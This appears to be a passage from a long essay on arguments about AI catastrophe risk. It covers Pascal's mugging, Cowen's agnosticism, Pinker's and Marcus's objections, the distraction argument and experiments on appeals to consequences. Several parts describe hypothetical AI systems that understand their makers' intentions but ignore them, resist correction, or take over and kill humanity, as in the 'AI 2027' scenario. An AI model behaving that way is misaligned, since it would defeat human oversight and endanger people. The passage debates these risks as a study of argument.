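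It also helps if the person checking does not know which answer a piece of evidence favours. Douglas recommends such blinding to keep people from seeing what they want to see, but notes that it sometimes fails. The pathologists could recognise slides from high-dose rats because those rats had other liver damage. Readers of an argument about AI catastrophe can nearly always tell which side it supports. But a reviewer can judge an experiment's design before seeing its results, and where blinding is impossible, two people who hope for opposite answers can check each other's reasons for rejecting evidence.

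### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

People who fear AI can make the opposite mistake and believe that catastrophe is coming because ignoring it would be disastrous. Critics often compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, Pascal thought reason could not settle whether God exists and argued only that believing is the best bet.

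In the modern version, *p* is the probability that God exists, and a believer gains an infinite reward if he does. If he does not, believing has some finite value *f*. The expected value of believing is

∞ × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = ∞

for any *p* above zero, while the expected value of not believing is finite. So one should believe, however unlikely it is that God exists. Jeffrey points out that "faith" in such arguments means committing oneself to a line of action, not accepting that a thesis is true. The wager therefore gives no support to someone who concludes from the stakes that AI catastrophe is likely.

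That person also counts the stakes twice. With a loss of 1,000 and a credence of 5%, a precaution that would certainly work is worth up to 50. If dread raises the credence to 50%, the person will pay up to 500, because the size of the loss has affected both of the numbers being multiplied.

Infinite stakes are a problem even for someone who uses them only to decide what to do. The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and they might reward different behaviour. Similarly, if extinction counts as an infinite loss, any chance that AI will cause it is a reason to stop building AI, and any chance that AI will save us from a plague or an asteroid is a reason to hurry. Both choices have infinite expected value, so we can't use the calculation to choose between them.

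*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue, shows that large finite stakes can be almost as troublesome as infinite ones. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to gain 100 happy days by giving up one, and because he always maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet. Bostrom credits the name of the problem to Yudkowsky.

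Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal reasons better. He gives the mugger perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning with 100 livres, and a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. He finds the larger promise less credible only because he doubts that the man has that much money. In the same way, a critic can argue that killing everyone is less likely than killing many people because it is much harder. Since that argument is about difficulty, it would apply equally to a welcome outcome that was just as difficult.

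Without some such fact, it is a mistake to infer a small probability from large stakes. Yudkowsky named this mistake in a 2009 post, *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. According to MinibearRex's summary of the post, people dismiss any gamble with a big payoff as another Pascal's wager, although the size of the payoff was not the wager's flaw.

Concern about AI is a Pascal's mugging only if the probability of disaster is minute. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the label does not fit attempts to reduce risks of one in ten, one in a hundred, or even a few orders of magnitude less. It suggests that something like one in 10 billion would qualify. Some arguments about the far future do rely on chances that small. *AI risk is not a Pascal's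 wager* criticises people who multiply septillions of future beings by a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping them. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents this kind of argument in a new dialogue, in which a stranger in a pub uses plausible facts about humanity's future to talk a descendant of Pascal into buying him a pint.

An appeal to high stakes also needs more than a risk above zero. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) defends the view that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. It grants that one objection lowers the probability but argues that the conclusion still holds because the risk is not zero, and it adds that this is not meant as a Pascal's wager. But almost any imaginable disaster has a probability above zero, including the ones a mugger makes up. To distinguish AI risk from these, a defender has to say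 roughly how large the risk is and give evidence for the figure.

*Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a forum post from 2026, argues that both sides usually focus on the probability of catastrophe when they should consider how likely their own actions are to change the outcome. In the post's example, God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to fix the result in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should still keep your wallet because the chance that the stranger can change anything is tiny. The post argues that the chance of making a difference is high enough in the case of AI, since most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. One commenter objects that work on AI safety also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, and that people in the field disagree about which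 projects do so.

The post's test gives different results for different people. A government whose rules would cut the risk from 5% to 4% has a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a catastrophe, while someone who donates a few dollars may have a chance closer to one in billions. The donor could reasonably object that the request for money resembles Pascal's mugging and still agree with the government that the risk is 5%. The comparison is an objection to acting on a small chance of preventing catastrophe, so it gives no reason to lower one's estimate of the risk.

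### From "we cannot know" to "it will be fine"

In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen set off a dispute about uncertainty with an essay on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The Free Press later republished the essay, *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). Cowen says that nobody at the start of printing foresaw the changes it would bring, and that nobody can foresee the long-term results of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is fairly unlikely, and calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility, "just like every other future you might be trying to imagine".

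The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. We would have no idea what was going to happen, but that would not be a reason to relax.

Alexander says he could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he tries three. The first is that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so we should expect AI not to. He answers that this depends on the comparison, since no major invention has wiped out humanity, but he claims that each more intelligent human species wiped out the one before it. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities, so its chance is 1%. He replies that we could make a visiting starship look as safe as we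 liked by thinking up more harmless reasons for its visit. The third is that we should treat a claim as false until someone proves it. He compares this to doctors saying early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

Cowen's claim that every specific scenario is unlikely has the weakness that Alexander identifies. If there are 1,000 equally likely scenarios and 50 end in catastrophe, each scenario has a probability of only 0.1%, but the probability of catastrophe is 5%.

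Alexander makes a questionable claim of his own, that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this rule can lead to contradictions, and that it isn't clear complete ignorance should mean equal probabilities. A person who knew nothing about AI would have to give 50% each to extinction, to permanent rule by machines without extinction, and to a future with neither, which adds up to an impossible 150%. Alexander did not use the rule for his own estimate, a 33% chance that AI will cause human extinction, which he said came from thinking about the question a lot. His main demand, that Cowen give a number and defend it, doesn't depend on the rule either.

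Cowen's essay contains a better argument than the three Alexander tried. He says that destruction is easier to imagine than the ways a society holds together, so the longer people argue about AI, the more pessimistic they become. If long discussion makes people pessimistic whether or not the danger is real, their pessimism is no better as evidence than a warning a researcher would have given anyway. But that is no reason to think the danger less likely, and the argument does not apply to experiments on AI systems, which can come out either way. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* adds that engineers can sometimes say confidently that a particular reactor design might melt down, even though nobody can predict the long-term effects of nuclear power.

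Cowen expected great upheaval, and he supported work on making AI safe and had helped fund it. Much of his essay makes pragmatic arguments for going ahead. He argues that the stable period most Americans have lived through is ending anyway, so standing still is not an option. He also argues that AI could help with other existential risks, that a pause might let China take the lead, and that international agreement is not realistic. Someone could accept these arguments while thinking catastrophe fairly likely. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said in May 2023 that people who fear catastrophe need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state to prevent something far from certain.

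Cowen and Price therefore put the burden of proof on opposite sides for the same kind of reason. Price considers the harm of ignoring a real danger, and Cowen considers the loss of freedom and progress from acting on a false one. Choosing between them requires estimates of both harms and of the probability of catastrophe, and neither writer provides these.

Cowen also applies his agnosticism unevenly. He says that nobody can predict the long-term results of a radical technology, but he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably. If the history of the printing press is too poor a guide to support a forecast of catastrophe, it can't support a forecast of benefits either.

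Jeffrey had criticised this kind of reasoning when he discussed how to act without any probabilities. One rule, minimax, is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. The opposite extreme is to judge actions only by their best possible result. Jeffrey objected that both rules presuppose "a great sensitivity on the part of Nature to human likes and dislikes", as if the world were out to harm us or to please us. He allowed that it might sometimes be wise to act with the greatest caution, but said that nobody had explained when.

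## How critics of AI catastrophe claims have argued

A writer who argues against warnings of AI catastrophe may be disputing that it will happen, objecting to public warnings about it, or opposing a policy such as a halt to AI development. Well-known critics often dispute the claim and criticize the warnings as harmful in the same article, so opponents can easily accuse them of treating that harm as evidence that the claim is false. One way to check is to set aside every sentence about the harm warnings do and see whether any reason to doubt the claim remains.

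### Pinker in *Enlightenment Now*

The psychologist Steven Pinker devoted a chapter of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* to existential threats. In an essay for The Globe and Mail adapted from the book, Pinker begins with the harm that apocalyptic thinking does:

- False alarms can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a "missile gap" that did not exist set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and the mere possibility of an Iraqi bomb served to justify the invasion of 2003.
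- Nobody can worry about everything. Adding exotic dangers to the list dilutes the urgency of climate change and nuclear war.
- People who think humanity is doomed may stop trying to save it. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that they had to focus on looking after themselves and those they loved.

Using the first two harms as evidence against AI catastrophe would be circular. The damage from a false alarm depends on the alarm being false, so we have to know that it is false before we can count that damage against it. Similarly, worrying about AI wastes attention only if AI deserves less of it than climate change does. Fatalism, however, could do harm whether or not the danger was real.

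Freitas-Groff (2018), in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, shares the worry about resources but objects that it begs the question, since we should spend money on AI "if and only if it is a serious risk". This is slightly too strong, because spending money on a serious risk is a poor use of it if money cannot reduce the risk. But we do need some estimate of how large a danger is to decide how much attention it deserves.

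The survey is weak evidence that talk of doom causes fatalism. Gloomy people may be more likely both to expect disaster and to focus on their own families, and the statements Pinker cites are not about AI. Some of the people most alarmed about AI have not given up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, quit OpenAI in 2024 and started a nonprofit to warn about the danger, as Alexander recounts in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). But we are less likely to hear about people who made the same estimate and gave up.

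Pinker does not treat the harms as evidence. Partway through the essay, he plainly rejects the negative appeal to consequences, writing that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real". He then gives reasons to think that many of the risks are not real. His case against AI catastrophe does not depend on anything before the quoted sentence.

Some of his reasons concern forecasts in general. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters, so he regards a stated probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 as little more than a statement of someone's confidence. He expects these probabilities to be too high, because people overrate dangers they can easily picture and because commentators who spread fear look serious and responsible. His main example is Y2K. The world spent about a hundred billion dollars preparing its computers for the year 2000, but many countries and small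 businesses did not prepare and had no problems either.

Schubert, by contrast, counted Y2K among the disasters that people worked to avoid. Pinker's comparison with those who did not prepare is the right kind of evidence for telling a false alarm from an averted disaster, though some of them may have been running software that others had already repaired. Such a comparison would be much harder to make for AI catastrophe, since a country that took no precautions could ruin those that did.

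Pinker also writes that exotic scenarios have "minuscule or unknown probabilities", which treats two very different cases as one. It makes sense to leave a scenario off a list of priorities if its probability is minuscule, but an unknown probability might be large. Alexander later criticised Cowen for also treating uncertainty as reassuring.

### Pinker's arguments about intelligence

Pinker gives his reasons specific to AI at greater length in *We’re told to fear robots*, another adaptation from the book, published in Popular Science. They address three of the four steps in the usual case for catastrophe: that people will build very capable systems, that the systems' goals will differ from ours, and that the systems will be able to resist correction.

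Steven Pinker argues against the prospect of a vastly capable system by describing intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", each suited to certain problems, rather than a single substance of which a machine could have an unlimited amount. He adds that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, which even a faster computer would need to do. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent AI that designs a better chip for itself and then discovers that it needs a factory, with energy and materials from all over the world.

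Pinker thinks that fear of a machine takeover confuses intelligence with wanting power. Humans have both, he argues, because natural selection is a competition, but engineers could design a brilliant system with no ambition. He had made the same point in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He also expects engineers to develop AI in small steps and test it as they go. His answer to an imagined machine that nobody could switch off is not to build it, as in the checkpoints argument.

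Steven Pinker calls some catastrophe scenarios "self-refuting". In these, an AI pursues a badly chosen goal with terrible results, such as turning human bodies into paper clips because someone told it to make paper clips. Pinker objects that the scenarios assume people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but "moronic" enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also assume an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant.

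This argument has the form of a reductio and does not depend on the outcome being bad. But neither of the combinations it treats as absurd is a contradiction. People who are gifted at one thing are often careless about another. An AI could also understand exactly what its makers meant and not do it, just as an employee can understand an order and ignore it. Pinker's own argument that intelligence is distinct from motivation allows for this, since it implies that an AI could understand people's wishes without wanting to fulfil them.

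Pinker answers in the Popular Science piece that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install. That settles only whether we should call the machine intelligent. In one of his examples, an AI keeps the water behind a dam at the right level by flooding a town, and the town would flood whatever we called the AI. The important question is whether training reliably gives AI systems the goals their makers intend, and only evidence about training can answer it.

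Pinker's remarks about the pace of AI progress have not held up well. In 2015 he called it "hype-defyingly slow" and expected plenty of time for feedback. In 2018 he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and he thought the concept barely coherent. Yet Alexander quotes a July 2017 podcast interview in which Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, said "We all think about AGI". These mistakes weaken Pinker's assurance that people will have time to correct their errors, but they do not affect his point about motives.

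### The exchange with Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates are a spectator sport that rewards zingers. He stood by his claim that most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous ("doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI catastrophe). The letter's subtitle makes a different point, about the effects of talking about AI in this way: "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive."

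"Preposterous", like "absurd", can mean either false or intolerable. Pinker seems to mean false, since his first example is the machine that consumes our bodies to make paper clips, and his earlier writing explains why he thinks that could not happen.

The letter lists four arguments. The first is that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to an all-knowing AI. On this argument, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can know only what observation and experiment reveal. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to expect this just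 below the human level.

He also defended the idea of general intelligence with evidence from humans, animals and AI models. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. Researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. The AI models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in each skill.

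Alexander then went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had argued online about GPT-3, which could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and adds one. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. Larger models did overcome them, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker had also doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". We should discount forecasters who have repeatedly been wrong about AI's abilities, whether their forecasts are reassuring or alarming.

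Alexander's evidence is a good answer to the idea that each AI system can do only one kind of job. It is less effective against Pinker's point about observation. An AI that surpassed every chemist would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial, but so would humans, so this limit does not keep machines below human level. An AI also would not need to know everything to overpower people, only to have a large enough advantage.

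The more useful question is therefore how much advantage extra intelligence brings, not whether intelligence is one thing or many. The writer Richard Hanania published an article on diminishing returns to intelligence before he discussed alignment with Pinker by email. If each further gain in intelligence brings less power than the one before, a machine far ahead of us on tests might be only a little ahead in a conflict. In weather forecasting, for example, small measurement errors grow so fast that even a perfect reasoner could not predict next month's weather in detail. It is hard to say whether taking control of a society is more like forecasting the weather or more like playing chess, where the stronger player nearly always wins.

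If Alexander is right on these points, he has supported only the claim that people will build very capable systems. He would need further argument to show what goals those systems would have and whether they would resist correction.

Alexander also called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and accused him of making or spreading remarks that people fear AI because they are male or paranoid. Pinker was puzzled and said that he attacks ideas, not people. Saying that someone believes in AI catastrophe because they are paranoid would be a poor argument, but it would be an attack on the believer, not an appeal to consequences.

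Pinker (2026) published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in November. It opens with a scene from "AI 2027", a forecast from April 2025 that Alexander helped to write. In one of the forecast's two endings, a superintelligent AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030, most people die within hours of a trigger signal, and drones hunt down the survivors. Pinker points out that Alexander puts the chance that AI will extinguish humanity between one in five and one in three, and that 2027, the single year the forecasters thought most likely, was about six weeks away.

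An uneventful 2027 would not refute the forecast. The killing in the scene Pinker quotes happens in 2030, and he acknowledges that the forecasters' median dates were later than their most likely year. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the next eight years. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the event has an 80% chance of coming later.

According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary written in the novelist's voice, Pinker dismisses Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". The phrase is a sharper version of his complaint from 2018, and he has a point, since nobody has measured how often civilisations survive superintelligence. But the objection counts against low odds too, so it weakens a judgement of "very unlikely" as much as an estimate of one in four.

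Robbins also observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. If so, it is hard to explain Pinker's doubts as a way to avoid a policy he dislikes, because he and Alexander disagree far more about the danger than about policy.

### Marcus on extinction by 2030

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, also took part in the 2022 argument, pointing out simple problems that GPT-3 got wrong. In September 2026 he responded to Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The title of Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, continues "by 2030", so he is rejecting the narrow claim that AI will kill everyone within about four years.

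Marcus first defends Coxon against false attacks on his character. Marcus accepts that many people at the leading AI companies sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone, and mentions Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee who puts the chance above 10% within a decade. But Marcus doubts that these people know much about how the world works outside their field. Their sincerity is evidence about what they have seen at work, but Marcus thinks it is poor evidence about whether machines could win a war against humanity.

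He then argues that a decade of "doomer" talk has made matters worse. He says each new warning that AI will kill us all brings in billions more from investors, which has made OpenAI and Anthropic richer and more powerful. He considers that concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. He adds that the safety research funded by the people giving these warnings has not solved the main problem.

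Marcus doesn't offer any of this as a reason to think extinction unlikely, and he argues for that separately. He doesn't believe machines are trying to take over the world, or will be soon. They are not yet superintelligent, though he presumes that one day they will be. Even if they had the motive and the intelligence, and people could not unplug them, someone would still have to explain how every human being would die as a result. He has never seen anyone do so with "nuance and sophistication". He thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He praises it as a call to take AI risk seriously but finds it unconvincing on how extinction would happen.

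The usual reply is that we can predict the winner of a contest without predicting the moves, as when a beginner plays chess against a grandmaster. The reply works if a conflict with AI would resemble chess. Marcus thinks people who predict AI catastrophe know nothing about how war works, and wars depend on factories, supplies and geography as well as on clever plans. Killing everyone is also much harder than winning, because some people live on remote islands or in submarines.

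The lack of a convincing account of how AI would cause human extinction is some evidence against extinction, and stronger evidence if capable people have tried hard to find one. But critics should decide in advance what would satisfy them. Otherwise they can fault a forecast without details for not explaining how extinction would happen, and dismiss a detailed one, such as "AI 2027" with its germs, chemical sprays and drones, as science fiction. Each added detail makes a story less probable, so a detailed scenario can show at most that something is possible.

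Marcus's objection also leaves out much of what counts as AI catastrophe, since people could permanently lose control to machines without going extinct. He does take the harm from AI seriously, however. In October 2026 he warned that AI will cause deaths and that self-regulation by companies is not enough, as Moriarty reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

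Marcus's claim that warnings about AI increase investment needs as much evidence as any claim about extinction. Investment rose while people were giving these warnings, but AI was also rapidly getting better at profitable work. Testing the claim would require finding out whether investors put in more after a warning than they would have otherwise. Even if Marcus is right about investment, that gives people like Coxon a reason to choose their words carefully, but it doesn't make extinction by 2030 any more or less likely than his other arguments suggest.

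### The distraction argument

Many critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. In a 2023 interview, reprinted by Briefly as *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, Marcus said "I don't know" about extinction and wanted society to focus on real dangers instead of far-fetched ones. He worried that fake images would decide elections, and that someone might use AI to disrupt markets and let another country take the blame, perhaps leading to nuclear war.

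Swoboda and colleagues, whose account of the checkpoints argument appeared earlier, call this complaint the distraction argument. They associate it with critics such as Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, a former executive at Meta. A simple version goes like this:

1. People have limited attention for the dangers of AI.
2. Talk of extinction takes up attention that would otherwise go to present harms.
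3. Present harms deserve that attention more.
4. So people should talk less about extinction.

Some critics argue that people should discuss AI's present harms rather than extinction. This argument is pragmatic because its conclusion is about what people should do. It would become a fallacious appeal to consequences if someone used it to conclude that AI will not cause extinction. Speakers can blur the difference by calling present harms the "real" dangers, which implies that extinction is not one.

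Whether present harms deserve more attention than extinction depends partly on how likely extinction is. Suppose an official can spend a day on rules against AI-assisted fraud, which would prevent 10 units of harm, or on rules for the most dangerous AI systems. If extinction would be a loss of 10 million units, the day is better spent on dangerous systems if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. If the whole risk is one in a billion, no amount of work could lower it by that much, and the distraction argument is right. If the risk is one in ten, a day's work might well do so. A critic therefore needs a separate argument that the risk is small before using the distraction argument.

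In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

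This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time, even if readers can worry about two things at once. Reading a few headlines is also very different from living through years of coverage. To find out whether extinction has displaced other subjects, researchers would need to compare what newspapers printed, what legislators debated and what funders paid for before and after the warnings became common.

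Coverage of extinction does not always displace coverage of other AI subjects. A newspaper that usually prints ten articles a month about AI might respond to a warning by printing twelve, leaving the other subjects with as much space as before. If it still prints ten and two are now about extinction, the other subjects lose a fifth of their space. Some remedies could also address both extinction and other harms. If a law required companies to submit their models to outside testing, the tests might catch a system that helps criminals as well as one that evades control.

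These experiments do not test Pinker's version of the distraction argument, which is about climate change and nuclear war rather than other harms from AI. The same questions would still apply, namely whether people who worry more about AI worry less about nuclear weapons, and whether governments move money from one to the other.

### Huang on "doomer" narratives

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, spoke about the effects of such warnings several times in 2026. In January, he said on the podcast No Priors that well-respected people had "done a lot of damage" by painting a "doomer narrative", according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*. He called it unhelpful to people, industry, society and governments, but said it would be "too simplistic" to dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists entirely. Gizmodo noted that he was objecting to warnings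 about jobs and surveillance as well as about the end of the world.

In March, Huang put it more mildly. Asked on a conference panel how Anthropic could have better handled its contract negotiations with the Pentagon, he said, "Warning is good, scaring is less good, because this technology is too important to ..." (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). He was therefore giving advice on how executives should speak.

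These remarks are almost entirely about harm. Huang was not trying to show that AI catastrophe will not happen, so he did not need to give a reason for thinking so. In January, the closest he came was calling the doomer narrative a "science fiction narrative", which suggests that it is false but gives no grounds. A listener could still easily think that he had refuted the warnings, as in Walton's Mexican War example.

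By May, Huang was giving a concrete example of the harm. He said that people who warn of an AI apocalypse mean to help, but that their predictions will backfire. It would be "hurtful", he said, if they persuaded graduates not to become software engineers and the United States then needed more engineers than ever (Fortune, 2026). The harm in this example depends on the prediction about jobs being wrong. If AI did replace most software engineers, the same warning would have kept graduates from training for jobs that no longer existed. So even as an argument about what people should say, Huang's example depends on a forecast about jobs. That forecast is of little use for judging a warning about human extinction, because the risk of extinction would not depend much on how many graduates study engineering.

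### How common the plain form is

None of the critics described above treats how bad an AI catastrophe would be, or the harm done by believing in one, as evidence that it will not happen. Pinker, Marcus and Huang all call talk of catastrophe harmful. Pinker and Marcus also give separate reasons for doubting that it will happen, while Huang offers no real argument on that question.

*Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a 2016 talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, comes closer to the plain form of the appeal to consequences. After promising arguments against the danger itself, Cegłowski says that even people persuaded of it should hesitate, because there is "something unpleasant about AI alarmism as a cultural phenomenon". Taken alone, this seems to treat unpleasantness as a reason for doubt, but Cegłowski is treating the behaviour of believers as evidence of how reliable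 they are. He compares the situation to meeting people in robes and beads who have an irrefutable argument that a UFO is coming. Most of us would sensibly assume that something was wrong with the argument, because such groups are usually mistaken. This reasoning is legitimate if such behaviour is in fact associated with false beliefs, but weak when better evidence can be examined directly, such as experiments on AI systems.

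Other critics object to the quality of the case or the motives of the people making it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the company Mechanize, are told by their critics that their work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complain that there is no standard argument for them to answer and, as the title indicates, that the predictions cannot be tested. If they are right, the lack of failed predictions does not support the warnings, but an untestable claim may still be true. In *The death of humanity* (2026), Messer claims that the end is not coming and that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something". This accusation about motives is a different argument from an appeal to consequences, even though Messer is clearly looking forward to "the most magical age in human history".

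Two older catalogues show how many other objections there are, but not how common each one is. Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) classifies the kinds of scepticism, looks for their root causes, compares them with scepticism about other scientific claims, and suggests ways to make AI researchers less sceptical. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) sorts the objections by the type of mistaken thinking involved, which assumes that the sceptics are mistaken. Sorting objections by the premise they attack would be more useful for judging them, because "progress will be slow" and "machines will not want power" need different evidence, whatever led someone to believe them.

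A handful of prominent writers is too small and unusual a sample to show how people in general reason about AI. We should least expect to find the appeal to consequences stated plainly in published articles, because writers have time to think of better reasons and face critics who will attack a bad one. If Turing was right that people seldom voice the "heads in the sand" objection openly, an author may decide that the conclusion is unbearable and only then find respectable arguments against it, and even a close reading of the article would not reveal this.

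## Experiments on disbelief in unwelcome claims

Experiments can show better than published articles whether people reject a claim because it is unwelcome. A researcher can make the claim more or less unwelcome while keeping the evidence for it the same. If people believe the more unwelcome version less, something other than the evidence must explain the difference. Psychologists have used this method to study beliefs about medical tests, climate change and crime. Argumentation theorists have asked the easier question of whether people recognise an appeal to consequences when somebody else makes one.

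### How people rate the fallacy

Some people openly reject a claim because they could not bear it being true. The Dutch novelist Maarten 't Hart wrote that he had been flatly against Darwinism because he felt it made everything pointless. He said that it must on no account be true, and that if it was, he no longer wanted to be around.

In a Dutch report, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2003) described an early experiment on how people judge appeals to consequences. They gave 48 short dialogues to 39 students aged 17 to 25, none of whom had studied argumentation. The students rated the last remark in each dialogue from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In 12 of the dialogues, a speaker defended a factual claim by pointing to good or bad consequences. One speaker claimed that love cannot be merely the result of a chemical reaction of hormones. Another 12 dialogues contained sound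 pragmatic arguments.

In their 2019 experiment, van Eemeren and Garssen tested whether people are more lenient when the speaker disguises the fallacy. Students at the University of Amsterdam recruited 31 adults, again without training, who rated 35 dialogues, five of each of seven kinds, on the same scale. The open fallacies included a version of the argument about the sun, and the disguised ones included Sanne's remark about rationality.

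The table gives the average ratings from both experiments. Its last row, from van Eemeren and Garssen's 2023 overview, covers fallacies that resemble a reductio ad absurdum.

| Form of the fallacy | Rating of the fallacy | Rating of a sound counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Like a pragmatic argument, open (2003) | 2.64 | 5.03 |
| Like a pragmatic argument, open (2019) | 2.10 | 5.58 |
| Like a pragmatic argument, disguised (2019) | 3.13 | 5.58 |
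| Like a reductio, open (2023 overview) | 3.92 | 4.39 |

The disguise raised the rating by about one point, but the rating stayed below the neutral 4. The experiment was small, with only 31 participants and five disguised dialogues. To hide its purpose, the researchers also included three kinds of personal attack. The participants ranked these in the same order as people in earlier experiments had, which makes it less likely that the group was unusual or misunderstood the task.

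The last row is more surprising, because people rated an open fallacy of the reductio type only about half a point below a sound reductio, whereas the gap for the pragmatic type was two points or more. They rated even sound reductios barely above neutral, so they may have found them hard to follow. If so, ambiguous words such as "absurd" might make it even harder to tell a fallacious reductio from a sound one, but that has not yet been shown. Van Eemeren and Garssen left this disguise for a later experiment, and their 2023 overview still reports a test of only the pragmatic disguise.

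In the same research project, people judged a threat less harshly when it could pass for friendly advice, and *For your own good* (2026) reports the same result from China. These findings support the general idea that ambiguity helps a speaker, but threats are a different fallacy, so they leave the question about "absurd" open.

These ratings suggest that most people would reject the argument "AI will not kill us, because that would be terrible" if someone stated it that plainly. But the ratings are a poor guide to how people reason about AI themselves. The researchers avoided emotionally charged subjects, and people can spot a mistake more easily in a stranger's remark about the sun than in their own thoughts about extinction. The participants also rated how reasonable each argument was, not how strongly they believed its conclusion.

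### When "that would be bad" does suggest "that won't happen"

People sometimes infer that something will not happen because it would be bad, and they are often right. In 2004 the psychologists Jean-François Bonnefon and Denis Hilton published experiments on what they called consequential conditionals. These are statements of the form "if P then Q" in which P is something a person might do and Q is a good or bad result for that person. One example is that if Marie has her television repaired, she will not be able to pay her electricity bill. They found that people who read this statement tend to infer that Marie will not have the television repaired. When the result is good, people tend to infer that the person will do P.

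Neither inference follows logically, since Marie may repair the television and regret it. But it is sensible to assume that she knows about the bill, wants to pay it and can decide for herself. If she has forgotten the bill, or her landlord orders the repair without asking her, the inference is no longer reasonable.

The inference also fails when P is not anyone's choice. "If the storm brings down the power line, Marie's food will spoil" has the same grammar but gives no reason to think the line will hold. Marie's dislike of spoiled food can affect what she does, but not the storm.

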